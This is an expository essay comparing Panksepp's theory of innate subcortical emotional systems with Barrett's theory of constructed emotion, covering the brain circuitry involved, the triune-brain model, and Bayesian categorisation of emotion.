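# Innate subcortical emotional systems versus emotions constructed by the cortex

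## The dispute and the brain structures it concerns

Scientists disagree about how the brain produces emotions, and about how much of an emotion a mammal inherits rather than learns. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who worked mostly with animals, held that mammals inherit seven emotional systems in circuits below the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and that these circuits produce raw feelings as well as behaviour. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, holds that the brain builds each emotion as it happens, from learned concepts and from its regulation of the body. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on how rats learn about danger, holds that inherited circuits control defensive behaviour while the cortex makes the feeling of fear. The dispute also matters to some AI safety researchers, including Steven Byrnes, who hope to copy some of the brain's innate drives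 into a machine. Their plan assumes that a part of the brain supplies these drives and that an engineer could separate it from the rest.

### Three meanings of "emotion"

A hiker sees a snake on the path. She stops abruptly, her muscles tense, and her heart rate and blood pressure rise. She feels afraid. Later she tells a friend that the snake gave her a fright, which puts the episode in the same category as a bumpy flight or a phone call from the hospital. The word "fear" covers the organised response of her body and behaviour, her conscious feeling, and the learned category under which she reports the event.

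The defensive reaction to a threat and the conscious feeling of fear can occur separately. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, cites experiments in which people saw threatening images too briefly to notice them. The amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe, became active and the body reacted, yet the people reported no fear. Conversely, a diagnosis or an insecure job can frighten somebody who has nothing to run from. In *What is An Emotion?* (2019), a dialogue between Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, Barrett describes how a child learns the category of fear. Her parents call her fearful when she cries, clings, hides or hits, and she learns to group together events that look nothing alike.

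Panksepp mainly explained the response, along with a raw feeling he thought accompanied it. LeDoux explains the response and the conscious feeling by separate mechanisms. Barrett explains how a brain makes an episode into an instance of a category such as fear, with the action and bodily changes as parts of that instance.

Researchers disagree about whether the two sides are talking past each other. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, come close to saying that they are. They define emotion as a bodily response to an outside event that promotes survival, and feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes. They argue that, on those definitions, theories of innate basic emotions, among which they count Panksepp's, explain emotion and Barrett's theory explains feeling. Barrett had already called this reading a misperception in her exchange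 with the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, because in her theory a concept of fear is also a plan for moving and for meeting the body's needs before they arise. Barrett, Atzil, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, went further and called the two approaches "intrinsically irreconcilable". Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, kept the distinction but described it as a difference of emphasis.

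The definitions are useful, but they don't settle the dispute for Barrett, or for Panksepp, who cared a great deal about what animals feel. Adolphs and Barrett also disagree about more than words. Adolphs thinks that humans and many other mammals share inherited circuits for emotions. Barrett grants that they may share circuits for actions, such as freezing, but denies that this makes them circuits for fear, since one observer of a motionless rat may infer fear and another may infer confusion and vigilance. Her concession matters because it separates the question of whether an inherited circuit makes the rat freeze from the question of whether "fear" is the right name for that circuit's activity. Somebody looking for an innate steering system needs to answer the first question, but can leave the second open for some time.

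### From the eye to the muscles

Signals from the hiker's eyes take more than one route. The most familiar runs through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the visual cortex. The cortex as a whole receives most of its sensory information through the thalamus, sends fibres to nearly every structure below it, and does most of the brain's perception, planning and conceptual learning.

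Another route leads to the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain. Its upper layers receive fibres from the retina and the visual cortex, and its deeper layers drive movements of the eyes, head and body. For rodents, danger tends to come from above and food lies near the ground, and *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) describes a matching division in their colliculus. The middle part receives input from the space overhead, and stimulating it electrically makes the animal defend itself or flee. The outer part receives input from the lower visual field and the whiskers, and stimulating it makes the animal approach.

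The colliculus in turn excites the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a column of midbrain tissue that organises freezing, flight, defensive attack and vocal calls. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes*, a study of mice with an altered gene, summarises how cells in the colliculus encode the salience of a looming shape and cells in the upper part of the PAG trigger escape once their input crosses a threshold. The PAG also receives signals from the amygdala, hypothalamus and cerebellum, and sends outputs down to the brainstem and spinal cord.

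The hypothalamus sits at the base of the brain. It receives signals about the state of the body, such as temperature, fluids and nutrients. It releases hormones and sends fibres to the midbrain and brainstem. It regulates the body and drives behaviours such as attack, mating and parenting. Cisek traces it to a cluster of cells that, probably more than 750 million years ago, set the general state of very early animals (hungry or fed, asleep or awake).

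The amygdala's inputs and outputs are clearer than those of most structures, largely because of experiments that LeDoux (2002) describes in *Emotion, Memory and the Brain*. Rats heard a tone, received a mild shock to the feet, and soon froze at the tone alone. Damage to the auditory cortex did not prevent this learning, but damage to the auditory thalamus or auditory midbrain did. LeDoux's group then found fibres running straight from the thalamus to the amygdala's lateral nucleus, and damage to that nucleus also prevented the learning. The lateral nucleus also receives signals from the cortex and hippocampus, and it passes signals to the central nucleus, partly through neighbouring nuclei. Damage to the central nucleus stopped the tone from raising blood pressure and reduced the freezing, because its fibres reach the brainstem areas that control those responses.

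Researchers have long argued about whether vision has a similar short cut in primates. The proposed route goes from the colliculus through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the amygdala, and many researchers have used it to explain how people react to snakes so fast. *Attention to Stimuli of Learned versus Innate Biological Value* objects that nobody had demonstrated a directly connecting pathway. Baldwin, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A conserved pulvinar projection to the amygdala revealed in macaque monkeys*, have since supplied part of the missing evidence by injecting tracers into the amygdala and looking for the cells that had taken them up. In the injection that labelled the most cells, about 53 percent lay in the medial pulvinar, which handles several senses, and about 37 percent lay in a visual subdivision that receives input from the upper colliculus. The tracing shows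 that the regions are connected, but it cannot establish that the same cells both receive input from the colliculus and project to the amygdala, or that a snake's image travels this way in time to affect the reaction.

The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a set of deep nuclei that help select one action over others. It receives fibres from the cortex and thalamus, and its output passes through other nuclei back to the thalamus and down to the colliculus. The midbrain dopamine cells lie in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They receive signals from the colliculus, the hypothalamus and many other areas, and release dopamine in the striatum, the amygdala and parts of the cortex. Dopamine affects an animal's current behaviour and also changes connections in the striatum, making actions that turned out well more likely.

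### "Subcortical" does not mean "innate"

The word "subcortical" describes where a structure is, not whether the genome specified its function, but people on both sides of the dispute conflate the two.

The striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum all lie below the cortex, and all three learn. The striatum learns which actions lead to reward. The amygdala learns which cues predict a shock. LeDoux's rats did not fear the tone until it was paired with a shock, and other groups prevented this learning by blocking one type of receptor inside the amygdala. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns to correct movements from their errors, and *Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* describes fibres running from it to the colliculus and the PAG. If a patient with a damaged cortex shows a fear response, her amygdala may have learned that response rather than it being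 innate.

Experience can also change an innate response. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice kept a longer safety distance from a threat after receiving an inescapable shock. The experimenters recorded from 1,395 cells in the colliculus of 31 mice. About 80 percent fired more around sudden accelerations, and most of those began firing before the mouse sped up. Three weeks after the shock, the firing preceded the movement by even longer.

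The amygdala is also hard to classify neatly in the other direction. Macaques that have never encountered a snake still react defensively to one, which suggests that the response is innate. They stop reacting this way after amygdala damage, even if the damage occurred in infancy. The amygdala may hold some inherited knowledge of snakes, or it may only relay a signal from another structure that detects them. Amygdala damage would stop the response in either case, so the lesion evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

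### The triune brain

Much of the popular appeal of a "subcortical emotional brain" comes from an idea proposed in the twentieth century by the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean. He argued that the human forebrain consists of three formations, inherited in turn from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. He compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and subjectivity. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) summarises the scheme as one in which the brainstem and basal ganglia ran movement and basic life functions, the limbic system (a ring of structures that includes the amygdala and hippocampus) added emotion, and the cortex added reason.

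Comparative anatomists reject the layered model of the brain. If it were right, the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors parted from ours about 520 million years ago, should lack the upper layers. But according to Cisek, its basal ganglia match those of mammals in all the detail studied so far. It also has a tectum, the fish counterpart of the superior colliculus, and a pallium, the tissue from which the mammalian cortex develops, with a visual map, a map of the body and a motor area. Cisek allows that the resemblance could have evolved twice, but thinks the detailed wiring points to common descent. Evolution enlarged and reshaped parts that early vertebrates already had. Steffen and colleagues compare the change to the evolution of the elephant's trunk, which is a modified snout and not a new organ. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* makes the same case to psychologists,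 whose introductory textbooks still teach the layered model.

None of this decides between Panksepp, Barrett and LeDoux, but it does remove one bad argument for innate emotions, that a structure must be emotional because it is old. An inherited circuit for escape is still possible, since it doesn't depend on the brain having evolved in layers around a reptilian core. Cisek's history of the brain includes inherited circuits of roughly this kind. In the lamprey's tectum, small objects excite cells that drive approach, while large looming ones excite cells that drive escape, and mammals have kept both arrangements. This gives Panksepp's view some support, but only a little, because a circuit for fleeing from large looming objects is much narrower than a system for FEAR.

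Steffen and colleagues also object that brain regions do not work independently of one another. This is true, but it is a stronger objection to MacLean's near-autonomous computers than to a steering system. Although the cortex sends fibres to the colliculus and can alter an escape, the two still do different jobs.

### Four tests for a steering system

The claim that the brain has a separable, innate steering system combines four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

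- The genome specifies the system's circuits.
- The circuits lie in tissue distinct from the brain's main learning structures.
- The circuits can organise behaviour without the cortex.
- The circuits send signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns and wants.

An animal's reaction to something it has never met, such as the macaques' reaction to the snake, is good evidence that the genome specifies that reaction, even if experience later adjusts it. Showing that the inherited circuits occupy distinct tissue is harder than it looks, because the amygdala appears to serve both learned and innate responses. The circuits must have their own location, but they need not be isolated.

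Behaviour without the cortex proves little unless it is organised. Fleeing, hiding and later coming out to feed would be much stronger evidence than a twitch or a racing heart.

The learning requirement distinguishes a steering system from a set of reflexes. A mouse that bolts from a shadow and learns nothing has a reflex. If it later avoids the place where the shadow fell, some part of its brain has signaled to the learning structures that the event was bad. The dopamine cells are an obvious channel for this signal, but *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* reports that in rats the approach part of the colliculus reaches these cells and the escape part apparently does not. It names the PAG and the parabrachial nucleus, another brainstem relay, as likelier sources of fast signals about danger.

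None of the four tests concerns feeling, so a steering system might pass them all even if LeDoux is right that conscious fear needs the cortex and Panksepp is wrong about raw feelings. It might also pass for some behaviours and fail for others, since escape is a much easier case than grief.

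## Panksepp's theory of seven innate emotional systems

Panksepp thought that mammals inherit a circuit for grief just as they inherit one for escape. He also thought that each circuit produces a feeling, which is a much bolder claim than that animals are born able to flee. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a review of the field, calls his approach the most prominent account of distinct emotions in animal research.

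Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, recount that Panksepp worked in a mental hospital as a student and decided that better treatments would require a better understanding of emotion. He couldn't do the necessary experiments on people, so he turned to animals. His main method was to pass a small current through an electrode deep in the brain, watch what the animal did, and then test whether it would act to get more of the current or to stop it. He combined this with drugs and surgical damage to the brain.

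### What counts as a primary emotional system

Panksepp called each of the inherited circuits a primary emotional system, and he wrote their names in capitals so that readers would not assume that FEAR in a rat is everything an English speaker means by "fear". In 2007 he listed seven criteria, which Tolchinsky, Ellis and colleagues (2024) quote in *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*. In plainer words, they are:

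- Certain stimuli activate the system without any learning.
- The system produces a coherent set of actions, along with bodily changes that support them.
- It can filter the information that reaches the brain from the senses.
- Its activity can outlast the event that set it off.
- Thoughts can trigger it.
- It can activate and direct complex thinking in turn.
- It generates feelings that matter in psychiatric illness.

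The requirement for coherent, lasting activity rules out simple reflexes. A blink is over at once, whereas a rat frightened by a noise stays wary after the noise stops. The requirement for feelings makes experience part of the definition. A circuit that organised a perfect escape but produced no feeling would not qualify, and this is roughly how LeDoux describes what he calls survival circuits. So Panksepp and LeDoux could agree about every connection in the FEAR circuit and still disagree about whether it is a primary emotional system.

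### The seven systems

The table summarises the systems, based mainly on Panksepp's own papers, and includes a few structures not mentioned earlier. The nucleus accumbens is the lower part of the striatum. The preoptic area is at the front of the hypothalamus, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST) is a small structure that connects the amygdala with the hypothalamus. The septum lies near the midline, in front of the hypothalamus.

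| System | Typical trigger | Behaviour | Main structures | Main chemical signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | A bodily need, something new, a cue that predicts a reward | Sniffing, exploring, foraging, hunting | Ventral tegmental area, lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens | Dopamine |
| FEAR | Pain, sudden sounds, the smell of some predators | Freezing, flight | Central and lateral amygdala, medial and anterior hypothalamus, upper PAG | Glutamate, corticotropin-releasing factor |
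| RAGE | Restraint, irritation, frustration | Hissing or growling, striking, biting | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, PAG | Substance P, glutamate |
| LUST | A possible mate, given the right hormones | Courtship, mating | Corticomedial amygdala, preoptic area, BNST | Sex hormones, vasopressin, oxytocin |
| CARE | Offspring, especially after birth | Nursing, cleaning and protecting the young | Preoptic area, BNST, ventral tegmental area | Oxytocin, prolactin |
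| PANIC/GRIEF | Separation from a parent or companion | Distress calls, searching | Upper PAG, medial thalamus, BNST, septum | Opioids, oxytocin and prolactin, all of which reduce it |
| PLAY | A willing companion, mostly in youth | Chasing, wrestling | Parafascicular thalamus, PAG | Opioids; stimulant drugs suppress play |

The systems are less separate in the brain than they look in a table, and even in the table the BNST appears in three rows and the PAG in four. Panksepp wrote in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007) that the systems have distinct subcortical substrates only "to a degree", and that noradrenaline and serotonin influence every emotion. A system in his sense is a network that shares many of its parts with other networks.

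### SEEKING

Suppose a hungry rat enters an unfamiliar cage. Its hypothalamus has detected the need for food. Panksepp points out that this happens well before energy reserves run dangerously low, so the animal can replenish them when it has the chance. Hunger and the novelty of the cage excite dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area. Their fibres run forward through the lateral hypothalamus to the nucleus accumbens, and the rat begins to sniff and explore.

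The same system helps the rat look for food, water, a mate or a way out of danger. When the rat finds food and eats, SEEKING dies down, and other circuits, some of which use opioids, produce the pleasure of the taste. Panksepp therefore objected to the popular idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure signal. He compared the feeling of SEEKING to the exhilaration of foraging. He saw the distinction that the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later drew between "wanting" and "liking" as a narrower version of his idea.

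The rat also learns from what it encounters before finding food. A smell or a corner of the cage begins to excite the system by itself, and the rat heads there sooner next time. Through this learning, a drive with almost no built-in goals acquires many.

SEEKING is by far the most general of Panksepp's seven systems, and arguably the least like an emotion. It also makes it harder to separate the innate part of the brain from the rest. The system includes the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum, so it combines an inherited drive with tissue that learns from experience.

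### RAGE, and why hunting is different

Holding a cat down activates a pathway from the medial amygdala through the medial hypothalamus to the PAG, and the cat hisses, strikes and bites. Davis and Montag describe lesion experiments in cats in which attacks triggered from the amygdala needed both the hypothalamus and the PAG, while attacks triggered from the PAG needed neither the amygdala nor the hypothalamus. The PAG can apparently organise an attack without these higher structures, which help determine when it happens.

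RAGE is unpleasant, so the animal learns to avoid places where it has experienced it. Cues that preceded the restraint can also come to provoke RAGE. The response can change too. Davis and Montag mention that people under threat have learned to reach for swords, and later pistols, instead of clenching their fists. Presumably an attack that removes the obstacle also ends the unpleasant state, which would make attacking more likely next time.

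Panksepp put hunting under SEEKING, even though a cat stalking a mouse also attacks. He based this on his doctoral work, in which stimulating some sites in rats' brains made them attack other rats in apparent fury, while stimulating others made them quietly bite a mouse. The rats worked to turn off the current that produced the furious attack and to turn on the current that produced the quiet one. Panksepp classified behaviour by its circuit and by whether the animal wants the state to continue, so he grouped hunting with foraging. Classifying it by outward result would have made both kinds of attack "aggression". Panksepp's way of classifying behaviour is one of the best features of the theory, because it gives a reason to depart from the everyday word.

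### Separation distress and fear

Panksepp thought that a puppy's cries for its lost mother come from a different emotional system than fear does. His main evidence came from drugs. Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam (Valium), reduce fear in animals but do little for separation distress. Very low doses of opioids calm the cries of separated animals but are less effective against fear. He saw a parallel in people, since the early drugs that helped with general anxiety did not stop panic attacks, which doctors treated with the antidepressant imipramine. He called the separation system PANIC because he suspected that panic attacks come from it.

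Separation distress and fear also call for different behaviour. A lost infant benefits from being heard, but it is safer keeping quiet when it smells a predator, and young animals do stop calling when a predator seems near. The two systems also involve different brain sites, although both run through the upper PAG.

Most of the drug differences are a matter of degree, and a shared chemical profile supports the link with human panic attacks less strongly than it supports the distinction between the two animal behaviours. But Panksepp also used the opioid idea to make a risky prediction, that sadness in people should come with low opioid activity in the brain, and a later scanning study supported it.

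### Three levels

Panksepp distinguished primary, secondary and tertiary processes. In his example, a young rat reacts to the smell of a cat but not to the sight of one. The reaction to the smell is a primary process and needs no learning. Once a cat has threatened the rat, the rat also fears the sight of cats. This fear is a secondary process, produced by conditioning. Tertiary processes involve thought. For example, a person may lie awake afraid because they are imagining what a medical test will show, without any smell or sound to trigger the fear.

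Panksepp thought that the primary systems respond to very few things at birth. A newborn mammal has the capacity for fear and a few innate triggers for it, and it learns the others from experience. Learning therefore has a large role in his theory, which he insisted could coexist with the view that people construct most of their emotional lives.

Panksepp was less conciliatory about conditioning. Researchers who pair a tone with a shock usually concentrate on how the brain links the two. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, suggested that activity in the FEAR circuit, including the feeling, causes the tone to become a trigger for that circuit. On this view, "reinforcement" is just a name for the way raw feelings change later behaviour. If he is right, the primary systems drive learning in the rest of the brain,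 as a steering system would have to. But the circuit's activity could drive that learning through some property other than feeling.

These levels do not match the division between cortex and subcortex, because the amygdala is involved in learning and Panksepp also includes it in the FEAR system. He described the brain as a set of evolutionary layers and used MacLean's triune brain as a symbol, but the seven systems do not depend on that model.

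Panksepp held that the cortex cannot generate a feeling by itself, but he gave it many other roles in emotion. In his theory, people use it to plan, to reflect and to recognize that they are having a feeling. It can prolong an emotion through rumination or calm it by inhibiting subcortical circuits. Together with learning and culture, it combines the primary feelings into jealousy, shame and hope.

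Panksepp also held that the cortex is essentially a blank slate at birth. Davis and Montag support this with brain scans of people blind from an early age, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read braille, and with experiments on ferrets, whose auditory cortex learned to process vision after surgeons redirected visual input to it. These findings show that cortex can take on a new function when its input changes, but not that it starts with no useful structure. The theory of seven systems does not depend on the cortex being a blank slate.

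### From stimulation to feeling

Panksepp's argument that these circuits produce feelings as well as behaviour has six steps:

1. Currents at particular subcortical sites make animals attack, flee, call or explore in an organised way. (Observation.)
2. Animals work to turn some of these currents on and others off, and they return to or avoid the places where they received them. (Observation.)
3. People who receive stimulation at corresponding sites report feelings that match the behaviour seen in animals. (Observation, with exceptions.)
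4. Rewards and punishments change behaviour because they feel good or bad. (Assumption.)
5. Animals therefore have feelings when these circuits are active. (Inference from behaviour to experience.)
6. The feelings arise in the subcortical circuits themselves, and the cortex does not have to read them out. (A further inference, about location.)

In *Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives* (Panksepp, Lane and colleagues, 2017), Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms openly say that they "started from the assumption" that rewards are rewarding because they feel good. They treat animal feelings as a hypothesis to keep until its predictions fail, and point out that researchers cannot measure feelings directly in people either.

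He defended the assumption by pointing out that people experience rewards and punishments. If the same circuits guide a rat's behaviour without any experience, something else must play the role of experience, and he thought "reinforcement" was an empty label for it. He accepted that his argument would be in trouble if rewards and punishments were shown to work unconsciously in people most of the time, but he said that no such body of evidence existed.

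This conclusion is premature. Dopamine's effects on the striatum provide at least the start of an explanation of reinforcement that doesn't refer to feeling. A feeling may accompany these changes, or be the same event under another description, but the animal's choices can't show either. The argument works better as an analogy. Rats and people have similar circuits and behave similarly when a current activates them, and people can report a feeling when this happens, so it would be somewhat surprising if the rat felt nothing.

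The human reports are therefore important evidence, and not all of them fit the theory. White (2026), in *Affect before diagnosis*, describes patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Some laughed and felt real mirth, while others cried without feeling sad. White counts both results in favour of subcortical emotion, but the crying patients are a problem for Panksepp, who held that instinctive behaviour and raw feeling are two aspects of the same activity. *Cognitive Conceptualism*, his 2008 reply to Barrett and her colleagues, describes raw affect as an aspect of arousal in these networks. He could answer that the current reached the machinery for crying without engaging the whole PANIC/GRIEF system. That may be true, but then emotional behaviour is not always a reliable sign of the feeling.

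The claim that feelings arise below the cortex needs separate support, because a rat might feel fear only after its cortex has received a signal from subcortical regions. Panksepp called this the less parsimonious hypothesis, since it adds a stage. He also argued that if the cortex made the feelings, stimulating it should be the easiest way to reward or punish an animal. But the least current is needed deep in the brain, and stimulating the neocortex (the six-layered part that makes up most of the human cortex) produces no robust reward.

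These results count against a theory that puts feelings in the cortex, but they aren't decisive. A small current at the start of a chain of events can have a larger effect than the same current at the end, and a crude current may disrupt a cortical process that depends on a complicated pattern of firing. Better evidence comes from animals that still work for brain stimulation after losing their neocortex. They show that the reward does not need the neocortex, though here too it is an assumption that the reward is felt.

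Even if all six steps are correct, they don't show that there are seven distinct feelings. An animal that turns off a current shows only that the state it produces is bad. Panksepp conceded that such evidence cannot reveal exactly what the animal is feeling. He also cited evidence that rats can tell stimulation of one rewarding site from stimulation of another, and that addicted animals can tell opioids from cocaine, so there is more than one kind of good state. But Davis and Montag think much more research is needed before anybody can be sure how many primary feelings there are, which seems right to me given the evidence.

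### Why seven?

Panksepp arrived at seven systems through laboratory experiments, not by deriving the number from a principle. In 1982 he recognised four, which he called Expectancy, Rage, Fear and Panic. By 1998 he had renamed Expectancy as SEEKING and added LUST, CARE and PLAY, and he usually wrote of "at least" seven. The list therefore depends on which animals the researchers used and which behaviours they could recognise.

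Panksepp excluded disgust from his seven emotional systems because he classed it as a sensory feeling, like pain. He distinguished sensory feelings from emotional ones and from bodily ones, such as hunger. He granted that some stimuli provoke disgust without learning, but he thought that it was closer to a reflex than to a flexible pattern of behaviour, that it faded when the stimulus went away, and that thoughts seldom set off the basic, sensory kind.

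Tolchinsky and colleagues reply that Panksepp was describing distaste, the rejection of something bitter. The DISGUST system they propose protects the body from infection. Sights, smells and slimy textures can activate it, often before the animal has touched anything harmful. They also criticise the criterion about psychiatric illness, because psychiatrists disagree about what causes most disorders, and using their opinions to define a basic emotion risks circular reasoning. Their strongest point is that much of the mapping used rats, which cannot vomit or retch, so an experimenter could have stimulated a disgust circuit without recognising the result.

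Herzl, Fuchshuber and colleagues (2025), in *The development and initial findings of a DISGUST scale*, agree with them and offer a questionnaire that measures how easily people feel disgust. A questionnaire can show that the trait is consistent but cannot locate an inherited circuit. Both papers also give an important role to the insula, which is part of the cortex. If DISGUST needs the insula, it fits poorly into a theory whose systems are supposed to work without the cortex, even if it meets the seven criteria.

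Social dominance is the other main candidate for an additional system. *Psychoanalysis and Affective Neuroscience* argues for a separate system of dominance and submission, with its own ritualised form of aggression. Panksepp thought the evidence insufficient, and Davis and Montag (2026), in *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales*, agree with him. They regard dominance as a learned strategy that draws on high ANGER (their name for RAGE), high SEEKING and low CARE, a pattern that also appeared in their questionnaires. They note that animals try to escape RAGE but willingly dominate others, so dominance and RAGE cannot be the same.

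Their case that dominance is learned is less convincing. Puppies compete for bones months before sexual maturity, which suggests that the behaviour does not depend on puberty hormones. But this does not show that it is learned, since play also appears early and Panksepp counted play as innate. Young macaques learn their rank from their mothers, but an animal could learn its rank and still inherit the urge to raise it, just as a rat inherits its FEAR system but learns what to fear.

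Solms (2018), in *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy*, keeps Panksepp's seven systems but describes them as needs: to explore, to find a mate, to escape danger, to remove obstacles, to attach to caregivers, to nurture and to play. Each need comes with an inherited plan of action, which the individual must adapt to its own environment. He accounts for dominance without adding an eighth system by treating play as the way animals form hierarchies and defend territory. He considers the exact number of systems an empirical detail. *Affective Neuronal Selection* instead proposes a fuller list, because a primary system should affect both an animal's survival and which connections survive in its developing brain.

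A more radical objection is that there should be no short list of emotional systems. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, classifies emotions by the particular reward or punishment involved, whether it arrives, and what the animal can do about it. He also argues that fixed patterns of action do not need emotions, because emotions are useful when an animal has to choose its own means to a goal. A brain could then inherit many specific rewards and punishments, along with some fixed actions, without inheriting a unified RAGE or CARE system. It would still have innate systems that guide learning, but they would not match Panksepp's seven.

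## Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

In Barrett's theory, "fear" is the name of a large and varied collection of events. A brain builds each of these events as it happens, using the same processes that it uses for perception and memory. Barrett thinks it is a mistake to look for a list of inherited emotions, whether that list is Panksepp's seven systems or the longer list of specific rewards and punishments that Rolls proposes instead.

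In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida trace the beginnings of this idea to the nineteenth century. Barrett's own first version, published in 2006, held that people start with affect (a state that is pleasant or unpleasant, and activated or calm) and that the mind turns it into anger or fear by categorising it. She later dropped this sequence, and in the current theory the brain computes affect while it is categorising rather than beforehand. Summaries often stay closer to the older version. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, for instance, lists affective sensations among the basic ingredients that combine with concepts to make an emotion.

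### How a brain builds an episode

Barrett's theory starts with how the brain regulates the body. An animal has to keep itself supplied with energy and other resources, and every movement uses some of them up. It does better to prepare for a need than to wait for a shortage. For example, the brain raises blood pressure as a person begins to stand, instead of waiting until she feels faint. Physiologists call this predictive regulation allostasis. Barrett thinks allostasis is the brain's main job and that perception, thought and emotion all serve it.

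The brain receives only the effects of events on the eyes, skin and internal organs. A racing heart may come from climbing stairs, drinking coffee or seeing a snake, and the brain has to infer the cause from similar situations in the past.

Take the hiker who almost steps on a snake. On Barrett's account, the episode goes roughly like this:

1. Before the snake comes into view, the hiker's brain is already reassembling parts of past episodes that resemble the present one, such as earlier walks on rocky paths. These give it a range of predictions about what may happen next and what her body should do.
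2. Each prediction starts as an abstract summary, such as "a threat to get away from". It becomes more detailed as signals travel down through the brainstem to the spinal cord, and across the cortex towards the areas that receive input from the senses. Her heart and muscles begin to prepare, and her brain simulates the sensations that the movement should bring.
3. Signals arrive from her eyes and body, and her brain compares them with its predictions. Any mismatch is a prediction error, which the brain can use to correct itself. Barrett equates this correction with learning.
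4. The prediction that fits best determines what she does and what she experiences. If her brain assembled it from past episodes of fear, this is an episode of fear.

In Barrett's account, the hiker's brain begins preparing to jump back from the snake before the hiker feels afraid. The experience of fear grows out of the sensations that the brain expects the jump to produce. Categorising the event is part of deciding what to do about it. This reverses part of the order most people would give, in which the hiker sees the snake, becomes afraid and therefore jumps back.

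The past episodes need not look or feel alike. Barrett and Lida compare emotion categories to the category of food, which can include a grasshopper in one situation and exclude it as a pest in another. The members of a category share a function, and the brain picks the function that matters at the time. The hiker's brain therefore puts together a category of fear for this occasion from whichever earlier episodes seem useful, rather than looking up a stored definition.

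### One racing heart, two emotions

Barrett and her colleagues often describe the categorising step as Bayesian inference, a rule for combining what one expected with what one then observes. In its simplest form the rule is:

P(category | signals, context) = P(signals | category) × P(category | context) ÷ P(signals | context)

The term P(category | context) is the prior, the probability of the category before the signals arrive. P(signals | category) is the likelihood, which measures how well the category predicts those signals. The result is the posterior, the probability of the category after the brain accounts for the signals. The last term only makes the probabilities add up to one.

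Suppose that a woman's heart races in 80 percent of her episodes of fear and 60 percent of her episodes of excitement, and that her brain is considering only these two categories. On Monday she is waiting in a clinic for the result of a biopsy. On Saturday she is at the start of a race she has trained for all year. Her heart is beating equally fast on both days. (The numbers are invented.)

| Setting | Category | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
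|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Fear | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 92% |
| Clinic | Excitement | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Race | Fear | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 25% |
| Race | Excitement | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 75% |

The racing heart is slightly better evidence for fear than for excitement in both places, but at the race the prior outweighs it. More evidence could still change the result. If she also feels sick, and sickness accompanies 60 percent of her fears but only 10 percent of her excitements, the probability of fear at the start line rises from 25 to about 67 percent. (This assumes that, within each category, sickness is no more likely when her heart is racing.)

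In Barrett's theory, the brain does not choose from a fixed pair of labels. It also partly causes the racing heart, because its plan for running a race includes a faster heartbeat. Each category comes with a different plan, so the brain prepares the woman to run if it settles on excitement but may prepare her to drop out if it settles on fear.

*Simulating Emotions* (2019) develops a formal model of this kind, which covers both inferring an emotional state and learning the concepts. The inference doesn't require learned categories. A brain that inherited exactly seven emotion categories could also use Bayes' rule to choose among them, and context would change its choice in the same way. Bayes' rule therefore explains how one heartbeat can belong to two emotions, but it isn't evidence that the categories are learned. For that, Barrett relies on how much emotions vary and on how children acquire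 them.

### Population thinking

Before Darwin, naturalists commonly thought of a species as a fixed type, with individual animals as imperfect copies of it. Darwin treated a species as a population of individuals whose differences are real, and the biologist Ernst Mayr later named this approach population thinking. An average can summarise the population, but no member has to match it. Barrett and Lida give the example of the average American household in 2020, which contained 2.53 people.

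Barrett and Lida apply the same idea to emotions. A person may be afraid of a bee, of starving in the woods or of losing a lover, and may act differently in each case. An angry person may shout, cry, go still or laugh, depending on whether the aim is to remove an obstacle, punish a rival or look powerful. Anger can even be pleasant. The opposing approach, which they call typological, also expects some variation, but around a core pattern that identifies the emotion. They regard that pattern as a fiction and only the variation as real.

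The same facial expression can also accompany different emotions. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) opens with a photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. She is the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just won a match.

Barrett and Lida dismiss the question of what makes all instances of fear fear, because it presupposes a type. They dismiss it too quickly, because people agree about how to use a category well enough to talk to one another even when it has no essence, as with "game", and a theory should explain why. Barrett's explanation, that people in one culture learn their categories from each other, is a better response than dismissing the question.

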